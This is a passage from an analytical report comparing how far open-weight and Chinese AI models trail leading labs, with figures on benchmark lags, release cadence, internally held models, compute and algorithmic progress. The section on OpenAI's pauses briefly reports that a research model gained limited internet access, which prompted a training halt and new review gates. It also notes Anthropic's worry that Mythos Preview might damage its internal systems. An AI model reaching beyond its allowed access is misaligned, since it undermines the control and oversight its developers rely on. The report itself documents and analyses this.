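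The remaining difference between the Stanford HAI and Epoch AI estimates has several causes. Users' votes can hide differences that hard benchmarks show, as they can among the leading labs. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a developer can raise its Arena rating by adapting to the platform. Finally, Stanford HAI measures the gap in a single month, whereas Epoch AI's seven-month gap is an average that includes the long time Chinese developers took to match GPT-4.

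The two sources agree on timing. In both, open-weight models came closest to the leaders in the summer of 2024, with Llama 3.1 405B, and fell back when OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September. The gap began to widen again while AI was still used mostly to complete lines of code, so AI-assisted research is unlikely to have caused the widening.

### Government tests and training for benchmarks

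The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results made the model look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI's method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model gets an ability and each task a difficulty, chosen so that the difference between them best predicts which tasks the model solves. GPT-5.5 came out at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 at 800. On this scale, a 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. How close DeepSeek came depended heavily on the test:

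| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics competition) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (translating software; unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; unpublished set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

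DeepSeek V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on well-known public benchmarks but was 16 or 17 points behind on the two tests with private questions. One explanation is that DeepSeek trained its model for the kinds of questions in public benchmarks, or that some of those questions had leaked into its training data. Another is that DeepSeek, like any company, reported the tests on which its model did well. CAISI has a mandate to promote American leadership in AI, which gave it a reason to find a large gap. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to rule out a faulty setup.

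Wider evidence supports the suspicion about public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, covers 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For each benchmark, it measures how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reached each of a series of scores. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high because testers, to keep their questions secret, often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work less well than the original. Some private tests have also been partly exposed to closed labs, which would let their models reach a given score earlier.

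A constant distortion would make followers look closer than they are without hiding a change in the lag. But if Chinese developers trained harder for public benchmarks each year, the distortion would grow, and their measured lag could stay at four months while the real one lengthened. The LessWrong analysis is some evidence against this, because private and public benchmarks show the same trend. On both, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since.

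This is the best evidence that the leaders pulled away from their followers as agents spread, but the gap was unusually small at the start. R1 appeared in January 2025, while reasoning models were still cheap to copy. Amodei expected that to change, so the gap was likely to grow somewhat even without agents.

CAISI's chart of American and Chinese models over time does not show the gap growing. The American lead tends to be roughly eight months throughout. In January 2025, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek was seven to ten months behind, which is about the same.

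### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the end of 2026

Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, the 3-trillion-parameter model Moonshot released in July. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at launch, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. No earlier open-weight model had come so close to the top of the index.

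EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by 4 December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the same index. New closed models had widened the gap from 3 points within six weeks. A chart ending in October would have shown convergence but missed the rapid divergence that followed.

A lag in months is steadier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another scale from Artificial Analysis, the Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over time. For several major open-weight releases, he counted the days since a public closed model had first scored as high:

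| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

The best Chinese open-weight model was closer to the frontier at its release in November 2026 than R1 had been in January 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind, counted from the day customers could use it. Amazon's model was almost three times as far behind, so an American developer with large computing resources did worse than a Chinese start-up.

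Lags measured at release understate how far behind followers usually are, because a lag grows until the next better model comes out. Raschka found that Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days at release to 93 by 3 December, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Kimi scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's averages include these waits between releases, which is one reason they are longer than release-day lags.

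Rankings of open-weight models also leave out Chinese models whose weights are not published. In mid-November, Alibaba launched one such model, Qwen4-Max, and claimed that it rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). A company's claim at launch is weak evidence, as DeepSeek V4 showed, but if this one is accurate, the open-weight figures overstate China's lag.

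Hacking tests are a check that relies less on popular benchmarks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at offensive hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that the lag was broadly unchanged. On three new "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into, Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, though neither model completed the hardest range.

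A model that is only a few months behind can score far lower. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in a joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% at exploiting software flaws, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. American models had made some of their largest jumps in hacking skill that spring, so even a model a few months behind missed most of the gain.

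### Whether the lag grew as agents spread

Another comparison based on public scores finds that the lag shrank. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks open-weight models on the Intelligence Index, puts the lag at 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in mid-2026. Much of that fall depends on starting with V3. R1 appeared less than a month later, and its lag on Raschka's index was a little over four months.

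| Source | Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models on the ECI | 3.5 months, 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months, January to May 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models on private tests | Shortest in January 2025 | 8–10 months, 2026 |
| CAISI | Chinese models on its own suite | Roughly 8 months | About 8 months, April 2026 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Open-weight models on the Intelligence Index | 9.8 months, December 2024 | 3.4 months, mid-2026 |
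| Raschka | Best open-weight model at release, Progress Index | 4.3 months, January 2025 | 2.1 months, November 2026 |
| AISI | Open-weight models on hacking tasks | 6–10 months, most of 2025 | 4–7 months, July 2026 |

The half-month increase in Epoch AI's estimate is well within its margin of error. The private benchmarks suggest a longer lag and the hacking tests a shorter one, so training for public benchmarks can't fully explain why the estimates differ. The figures show that the lag didn't double on every kind of task between 2025 and 2026, but it could have grown by a month or two on work that public benchmarks cover badly.

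The score gap is a better test of lead amplification than the time lag, because the gap can widen even if the lag holds steady. If the leaders had doubled their pace to 28 points a year with followers still six months behind, the gap would have reached 14 points. In August 2026, Kimi K3 was about 5 points behind the best public model on the ECI, compared with an average of 8 points for open-weight models earlier in the year. The fall from 8 to 5 is within the margin of error, but a gap of 14 would have been obvious.

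The followers were using agents too. MiniMax said in February that its own model wrote 80% of its new code, so the comparison is between developers with better and worse agents. Other factors, such as chip shortages and distillation, also affected the gap. The comparison covers only models that the public could use. Raschka notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the followers were further behind than these figures show.

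## How often labs release models, and what they hold back

Release dates matter to lead amplification for two reasons. A lab whose research speeds up may launch models more often. A lab can also use a new model in its own research before launch, possibly for months, while no one else can.

### A count under one rule

The count below includes a model only if it was, at release, the most capable general-purpose language model its developer had offered to ordinary customers. It excludes cheaper models, specialized coding models, unnumbered updates, "Pro" versions, and models available only to vetted users. A plus sign means "at least."

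| Lab | Jan–Jun 2024 | Jul–Dec 2024 | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 | Jul–Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2: Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 2: 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 | 3: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 4: Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Fable 5 | 3: Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI | 1: GPT-4o | 2: o1-preview, o1 | 2: GPT-4.5, o3 | 3: GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 | 2: GPT-5.4, 5.5 | 3: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |
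| Google DeepMind | 2: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 1.5 Pro | 1: 2.0 Flash | 2: 2.0 Pro, 2.5 Pro | 1: 3 Pro | 1: 3.1 Pro | 4: 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash, 4 Argon, 4 Carbon |
| xAI | 1: Grok-1.5 | 1: Grok-2 | 1: Grok 3 | 2: Grok 4, 4.1 | 1+ | 2+, including Grok 4.7 |
| Meta | 1: Llama 3 | 1: Llama 3.1 | 1: Llama 4 | 0 | 1: Muse Spark | 2+, including Muse Spark 1.3 |
| DeepSeek | 1: V2 | 2: V2.5, V3 | 1: R1 | 2: V3.1, V3.2 | 1: V4 | 0+ |
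| Moonshot | 0 | 0 | 1: Kimi K1.5 | 2: K2, K2 Thinking | 2: K2.5, K2.6 | 2: K3, K3.1 Pro |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 12+ | 16+ |

Some cases are borderline. Opus 5, launched on 24 July 2026, doesn't qualify because Anthropic's *Release notes* describe it as near Fable 5's level at half the price. Opus 5.5 qualifies because it beat Fable 5.1 on nearly every test in the comparison that accompanies Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

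In *The Release Clock*, Segreto used a looser rule for the same seven labs, counting all "flagship text and reasoning releases", and found 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026 alone. The stricter count is almost the same for 2025, at 23, but its rate then stays about level while Segreto's nearly doubles. Many of the extra launches in early 2026 were probably not their developer's best model.

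The next table shows the median number of weeks between counted releases, with each interval assigned to the year it ended. It leaves out xAI, Meta and DeepSeek because their records are too sparse or incomplete for a useful median in 2026.

| Lab | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 10 | About 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Moonshot | – | 21 | 12 |

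Intervals between releases shortened at all four labs, and the largest cut between 2025 and 2026 was at Moonshot, a follower. OpenAI led the ECI at the start of 2026, but its intervals barely changed that year. Most of its shortening came between 2024 and 2025, before its researchers relied much on agents. Anthropic's record fits lead amplification best, because its intervals kept shrinking as its staff used agents more, but it began 2026 in third place among these labs. Each median is based on only two to seven intervals, so one late model can move it by weeks. Google's median for 2026 is six weeks, even though 25 weeks passed between Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash.

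Other counts differ on which labs sped up. *Plotting AI model release cadence*, a post from June 2026, found that Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating while three other labs were not. It also says Google "sprinted" in the second quarter of 2026, although Google released nothing in that quarter stronger than its February model. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days between July and 22 September. The investor Tunguz, using Artificial Analysis's catalogue of models, found no upward trend in the major labs' monthly releases after November 2025. Jumps of at least 3 points in the best score on Artificial Analysis's index came about three and a half months apart.

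### Four Gemini 4 models in five weeks

The most striking burst of releases in the record is Google's in autumn 2026, when it released four models in 36 days, or one every 12 days on average. It opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October, Carbon on 10 November and Neon on 18 November. EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026) dates the fourth, Hydrogen, to November as well.

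Only two of them raised the level of Google's best model. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called Carbon Google's strongest model, while *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) described Neon as mid-tier. The four offered customers different trade-offs between speed and depth, a range that a lab can produce from one research advance.

The burst also followed a long wait. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes Reuters as reporting that Argon arrived after "months of delays". Measured from Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, Google released the four Gemini 4 models at an average of one every 68 days. Measuring from October instead would suggest that Google had become several times faster, but the same launches could equally be a backlog of delayed models.

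Kavukcuoglu's reported explanation was recursive self-improvement, though Faisal notes that the phrase is the *Financial Times*'s summary. The only concrete gain Faisal cites is from 2025, when Google's AlphaEvolve agent cut Gemini's training time by about 1%, far too little to explain the autumn schedule.

### Why launch dates say little about research speed

Version numbers follow no common scale. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, six weeks after GPT-4.5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and reported a success rate of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. A count of releases gives Fable 5.2 the same weight as Opus 4.1, a modest update from the summer of 2025.

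A lab can also release models more often without progressing faster, by dividing the same progress into smaller parts. If its models gain 14 points a year, it can release a 7-point improvement every six months or an improvement of just over one point every month. Further training makes small releases easier because a lab can improve a finished model without repeating its pretraining, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

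Competition also affects when labs release models. In the first three days of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all launched models, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that everyone was speeding up, but partly attributed the cluster to people returning from their summer holidays. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, said companies were competing for customers' budgets and trying to show that they were innovating at least as fast as rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI were also courting investors ahead of planned share sales. Later that month, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic launched four models within two days, timing that their research alone would not explain.

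Dividing the capability gained by the time elapsed avoids much of this. The next table shows the results, using the earlier Epoch AI scores for the leading labs, which run to 13 August 2026. OpenAI's scores include its Pro models, but the release count excludes them.

| Lab | Releases, 2025 | Points gained per year | Points per release | Releases, 1 Jan–13 Aug 2026 | Points gained per year | Points per release |
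|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 15.7 | 3.1 | 4 | 20 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 12.4 | 2.5 | 3 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 17.9 | 6.0 | 2 | 7 | 2.1 |

Anthropic's yearly rate of releases and the pace of its score gains both rose by about 30%, so it was not merely spreading the same progress over more releases. Google released models at almost the same rate in both periods, but the pace of its score gains fell by more than half. Annual rates for 2026 have an error of roughly 6 points because they are extrapolated from seven months, so Anthropic's rise could be noise, though Google's fall is less likely to be.

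According to Epoch AI, the best score across all developers has risen linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year. Over much the same period, the rate of launches in Segreto's count more than tripled, from 12 a year to 23 in six months. If launches tracked research speed, the rise in the best score should have accelerated sharply.

### Mythos Preview, from staff to public

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how long a leading lab can have a model to itself. Early signs during training suggested unusually strong abilities, and Anthropic worried that the model might damage its internal systems. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour alignment review before opening an early version to staff on 24 February 2026. This was the first time the company had arranged such a review before widespread internal use.

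Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but decided against general release, largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Access then widened in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff gained an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Selected partners gained Mythos Preview for defensive security work, under Project Glasswing |
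| 2 June | About 150 more organisations joined Project Glasswing |
| 9 June | The public gained Claude Fable 5, and vetted partners gained Claude Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | All customers lost both models after a US export control directive |
| 26 June | Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | The public regained Fable 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations |
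| 9 November | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations |

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before any partner did, and for 105 days before the public could use a model in its class. The public then received a successor, and Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, with extra safeguards on Fable 5.

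Even after a lab releases a model, rivals may not get the same research tool that the lab has. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" among the categories of request that its models refuse. The notes don't define these categories, but the names suggest that Anthropic blocks some requests for help with building competing models and some attempts to copy a model's reasoning.

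A head start of 105 days is substantial, worth about 8 points of progress at the 29 points a year that METR estimated for Anthropic. But lead amplification also requires that the private model sped up the research that followed, and the early evidence on that was thin. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend. It attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. According to passages reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances, who had worked without significant help from the weaker models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details were sensitive.

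Anthropic reports in the same passages that staff credited Mythos Preview with major independent contributions in its first weeks, and that those claims failed on closer inspection. So by Anthropic's account, the model was not a product of the feedback loop and did not immediately start one. It could still have helped with later models, but the public scores don't show a resulting advantage over OpenAI. When both companies launched new models in early September, OpenAI's scored two points higher on the ECI.

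### What OpenAI and Google kept internal

OpenAI has published no comparable chronology. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was its first model "instrumental in creating itself", so staff were using early versions before the launch. In August Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, said that OpenAI was holding back its next model, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*. He also said that Anthropic had finished training a model called Metis in February without formally releasing it. Metis may be another name for Mythos Preview, since the date fits.

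Dylan Patel claimed more broadly that the gap between public and internal models was growing because companies feared regulators, and that open-weight developers would find it harder to catch up. That could amplify the leading labs' lead. However, he was speaking during a lull in releases, and GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both appeared within about two weeks. No lab has published the dates needed to check whether its average release delay rose.

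Only the last stage of Google's delays is visible. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google described Argon on 30 September while a small group tested it, with a focus on cyber defence. The public got access 13 days later. Carbon also went first to cyber defenders, on 28 October, and became generally available 13 days later. It is not known how long Google's researchers had used either model before then. By November, Google was also working on a further generation. According to Faisal, Kavukcuoglu said on a podcast that month that agents controlled only a small part of the computing power used to train it.

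### How a three-month delay changes the gap

Suppose two labs have equally good internal models and both improve by 14 points a year. One releases each model a month after finishing it, and the other waits four months. On a public index, the second lab always trails by 3.5 points, although neither is ahead internally. If both speed up to 29 points a year, the apparent gap grows to more than 7 points. A chart of public scores would then seem to show lead amplification, even though both labs sped up equally and the difference in their release delays stayed the same.

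If the cautious lab is three months ahead internally, the same three-month delay would make its public models level with its rival's. Its researchers would have better tools the whole time, but no outside measurement would reveal the lead.

OpenAI's public lead on the ECI, which reached 5.8 points in April 2026, may have reflected only a difference in release policy. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for two months. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, it would have scored close to 162.5, slightly above the 161.7 of OpenAI's best public model. OpenAI presumably also had internal models stronger than its public ones, so this doesn't show that Anthropic was ahead.

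Government review could lengthen the delays. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote on 19 August that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", and cited a White House plan to vet the strongest models before wide release. If a rule delayed all American models equally, the order of the American labs would stay the same, but Chinese developers not subject to the rule would look closer to the American labs than they were.

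### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice that summer and autumn. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes this second pause and says a model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

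Both pauses fall within the gaps before GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so any series of OpenAI's release intervals should mark them. The pauses probably had little direct effect. Together they lasted about 25 days, in which a lab gaining 14 points a year would gain about one point, and the August pause stopped only part of the work.

OpenAI kept releasing models during the second pause. It released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, two days into the pause, and GPT-6.1 Sol about a week later. The training of its strongest models had stopped for those eleven days, but anyone judging by its releases would have thought the lab was working at full speed.

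## Other causes that could widen or narrow the gaps

Besides using AI to assist their research, the labs adopted a new training method, multiplied their chips and revenue, and learned from one another's models between 2024 and 2026. Any of these changes could widen or narrow the gaps on its own.

### The acceleration of 2024

AI progress nearly doubled in speed before coding agents were widely used. Epoch AI took the best ECI score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines. The score rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. Only 17 models set a new best score in those four years, but when Epoch AI resampled them, two lines did better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the criterion.

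Epoch AI linked the change to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and to the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning. Because software can check answers in mathematics and coding, labs can use reinforcement learning to train these models on enormous numbers of problems without paying people to mark the answers. Many benchmarks use problems of this kind, which helps explain why scores rose so quickly.

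Reasoning models could still explain the bend, even though it comes in April, five months before OpenAI released the first ones. The fitting method probably dates the bend too early. Two lines that have to meet can't show a sudden jump, and o1-mini raised the best score by more than six points in a day. The best-fitting bend then tends to fall some months before the jump. A later Epoch AI analysis dated the change to September 2024. The interval around the April date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends six months before Claude Code launched.

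Coding agents came too late to cause this acceleration, but it was about as large as Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration roughly a year later, which METR attributes mostly to AI. METR may be right, but we can't infer the cause of an acceleration from its size.

A new method can also widen the gaps for a while, as o1-mini did until OpenAI's rivals built reasoning models of their own.

### Computing power by lab

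A lab with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American labs used at the end of 2025, including both owned and rented chips. The estimates are in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that one Google TPUv7 chip counts as 2.3 H100s because it can do about 2.3 times as many basic operations. The table shows these estimates beside the labs' ECI scores.

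| Lab | Compute, December 2025 (million H100s) | 90% interval | Best ECI, 1 January 2026 | Best ECI, 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 155.1 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 153.1 | 154.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 150.0 | 162.5 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 133.0 | 152.6 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 146.9 | 152.1 |

In January the three labs with the most computing power had the three best scores, in the same order. By July Anthropic was the only exception to this order. Five labs are too few to prove much, and most of the intervals overlap, but computing power alone explains much of the ranking. It also makes Meta's recovery in 2026 less surprising, since a lab with around a million H100s has enough computing power to start again.

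These totals include chips used to serve customers. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between serving customers and research in 2025, which would leave about 870,000 H100s for experiments and training at the end of the year. In 2024 a larger share went to research, and most of that was used for experiments rather than final training runs. A lab with fewer chips and fewer users could therefore run as many experiments as OpenAI.

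Anthropic's spending on computing power grew faster than OpenAI's in 2026. OpenAI committed about $50 billion for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, and says it was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. If capacity grew in line with spending, Anthropic's computing power would rise from 68% of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 to 91% a year later. Anthropic also caught up with OpenAI on the ECI during 2026.

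Growth in computing power explains Anthropic's acceleration less well. The company's spending on computing power has grown about fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, and steady growth would only maintain the earlier pace of progress. METR was also confident that Anthropic's training compute had not begun to grow faster.

Revenue can compound a lead even if AI does none of the research. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better models. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. This loop would widen the gaps, just as lead amplification would. But Google and Meta can pay for chips with revenue from their other businesses while their models trail, and a lab that is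 short of chips can rent them, sometimes from a competitor. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

### Better methods or bigger training runs

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is evidence against the simplest chip-based explanation for the gaps. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

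Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from June 2024, took about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so most of the 2026 models used less than four times as much. It estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, over seven times the estimate for GPT-5. Yet GPT-5, released a month later, scored 2.6 points higher than Grok 4 on the ECI.

Kaplan's figure covers most Claude models, but perhaps not the strongest. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but a reply there points out that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic reached the top of the rankings with these models. If Mythos Preview's jump came mainly from a larger training run, it is weak evidence that research had sped up.

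Not all algorithmic progress comes from AI. Some comes from people, who need chips to test new methods. The operation count for a final training run excludes the failed experiments that came before it. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs don't grow much. McCandlish also said Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data. If Anthropic is right, some of its methods have not yet spread to other labs.

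Outsiders can't easily check this because estimates of algorithmic progress are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that relaxing some statistical assumptions would change certain estimates almost tenfold. Better data may account for most of the progress that analysts credit to new algorithms. Some methods also help much more in large training runs than in small ones.

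Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of how this affects a lab's own figures. A lab trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the lab used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old methods might need just 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. The rest of the apparent gain came from the larger training run.

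Davidson considers this a small bias for a lab that measures its progress every few months. The bias could matter more for the gaps between labs. If a method makes training four times as efficient in a large run but only 1.1 times in a much smaller one, a follower with few chips gains little even if it knows exactly what the leader did.

### Chips that run AI researchers

Computing power and AI-assisted research are hard to separate, because agents run on chips too. A lab with twice as many chips as its rival can run twice as many AI researchers, even if its model is no better. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A lab that buys chips may therefore gain more AI labour than the number of chips suggests.

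Better AI also gives a lab a reason to buy more chips. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to proportionally increase their computing power for experiments. Accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to below half.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

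labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes labour 1.9 times as productive and the lab raises its research compute by the same factor, progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. The productivity gain alone would make progress 1.42 times as fast, providing 47% of the increase. The extra compute alone would make it 1.34 times as fast, providing 37%. The remaining 16% appears only when the lab has both, so there is no unique way to divide it between them.

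Kwa guessed in July that if research compute stayed the same, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double Anthropic's overall pace. Greenblatt's formula gives the same figure.

Tadepalli's argument can explain the acceleration only if research compute grew faster after October 2025 than before. METR's finding about training compute may not settle this, because it may not cover compute used for experiments. Even if Tadepalli is right, some of the chips' contribution would be an indirect effect of AI, since better AI was the reason for buying them. This effect could still amplify a lead, but it would be easier to match, because a rival with enough money could buy the same chips without having the better model.

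### What followers can copy

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines whether a lab with a tenth of its rivals' computing power can make up the difference by using what it has more efficiently.

A lab with few chips could try to invent better methods faster than its rivals. Scarcity encourages this. DeepSeek, for example, developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. But testing whether a method works at large scale takes many chips. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. The leading American labs also pay more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000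 a year, roughly twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Labs that are behind can catch up by copying, which is easier than inventing. Methods spread through published papers, gossip and new hires, and a rival's success shows other labs that an idea is worth pursuing. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came fairly close to its performance within seven months, knowing only the general design. Several labs followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI heard that Anthropic had reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of its announcement. One of the models that followed, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, perhaps a tenth of what o1 needed, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

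Epoch AI doubts that copying can offset a tenfold shortage. Leading labs also read their followers' papers, and researchers move between labs in both directions. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would make further progress in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they still have to search for methods despite copying. Studies of other industries suggest similar limits. In one, a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a company's own market value by only 2% to 3%.

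Distillation helps followers more, because they can train on a leader's outputs without knowing how the leader built its model. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on about 800,000 examples from R1. The results show which skills transfer best:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (science questions) |
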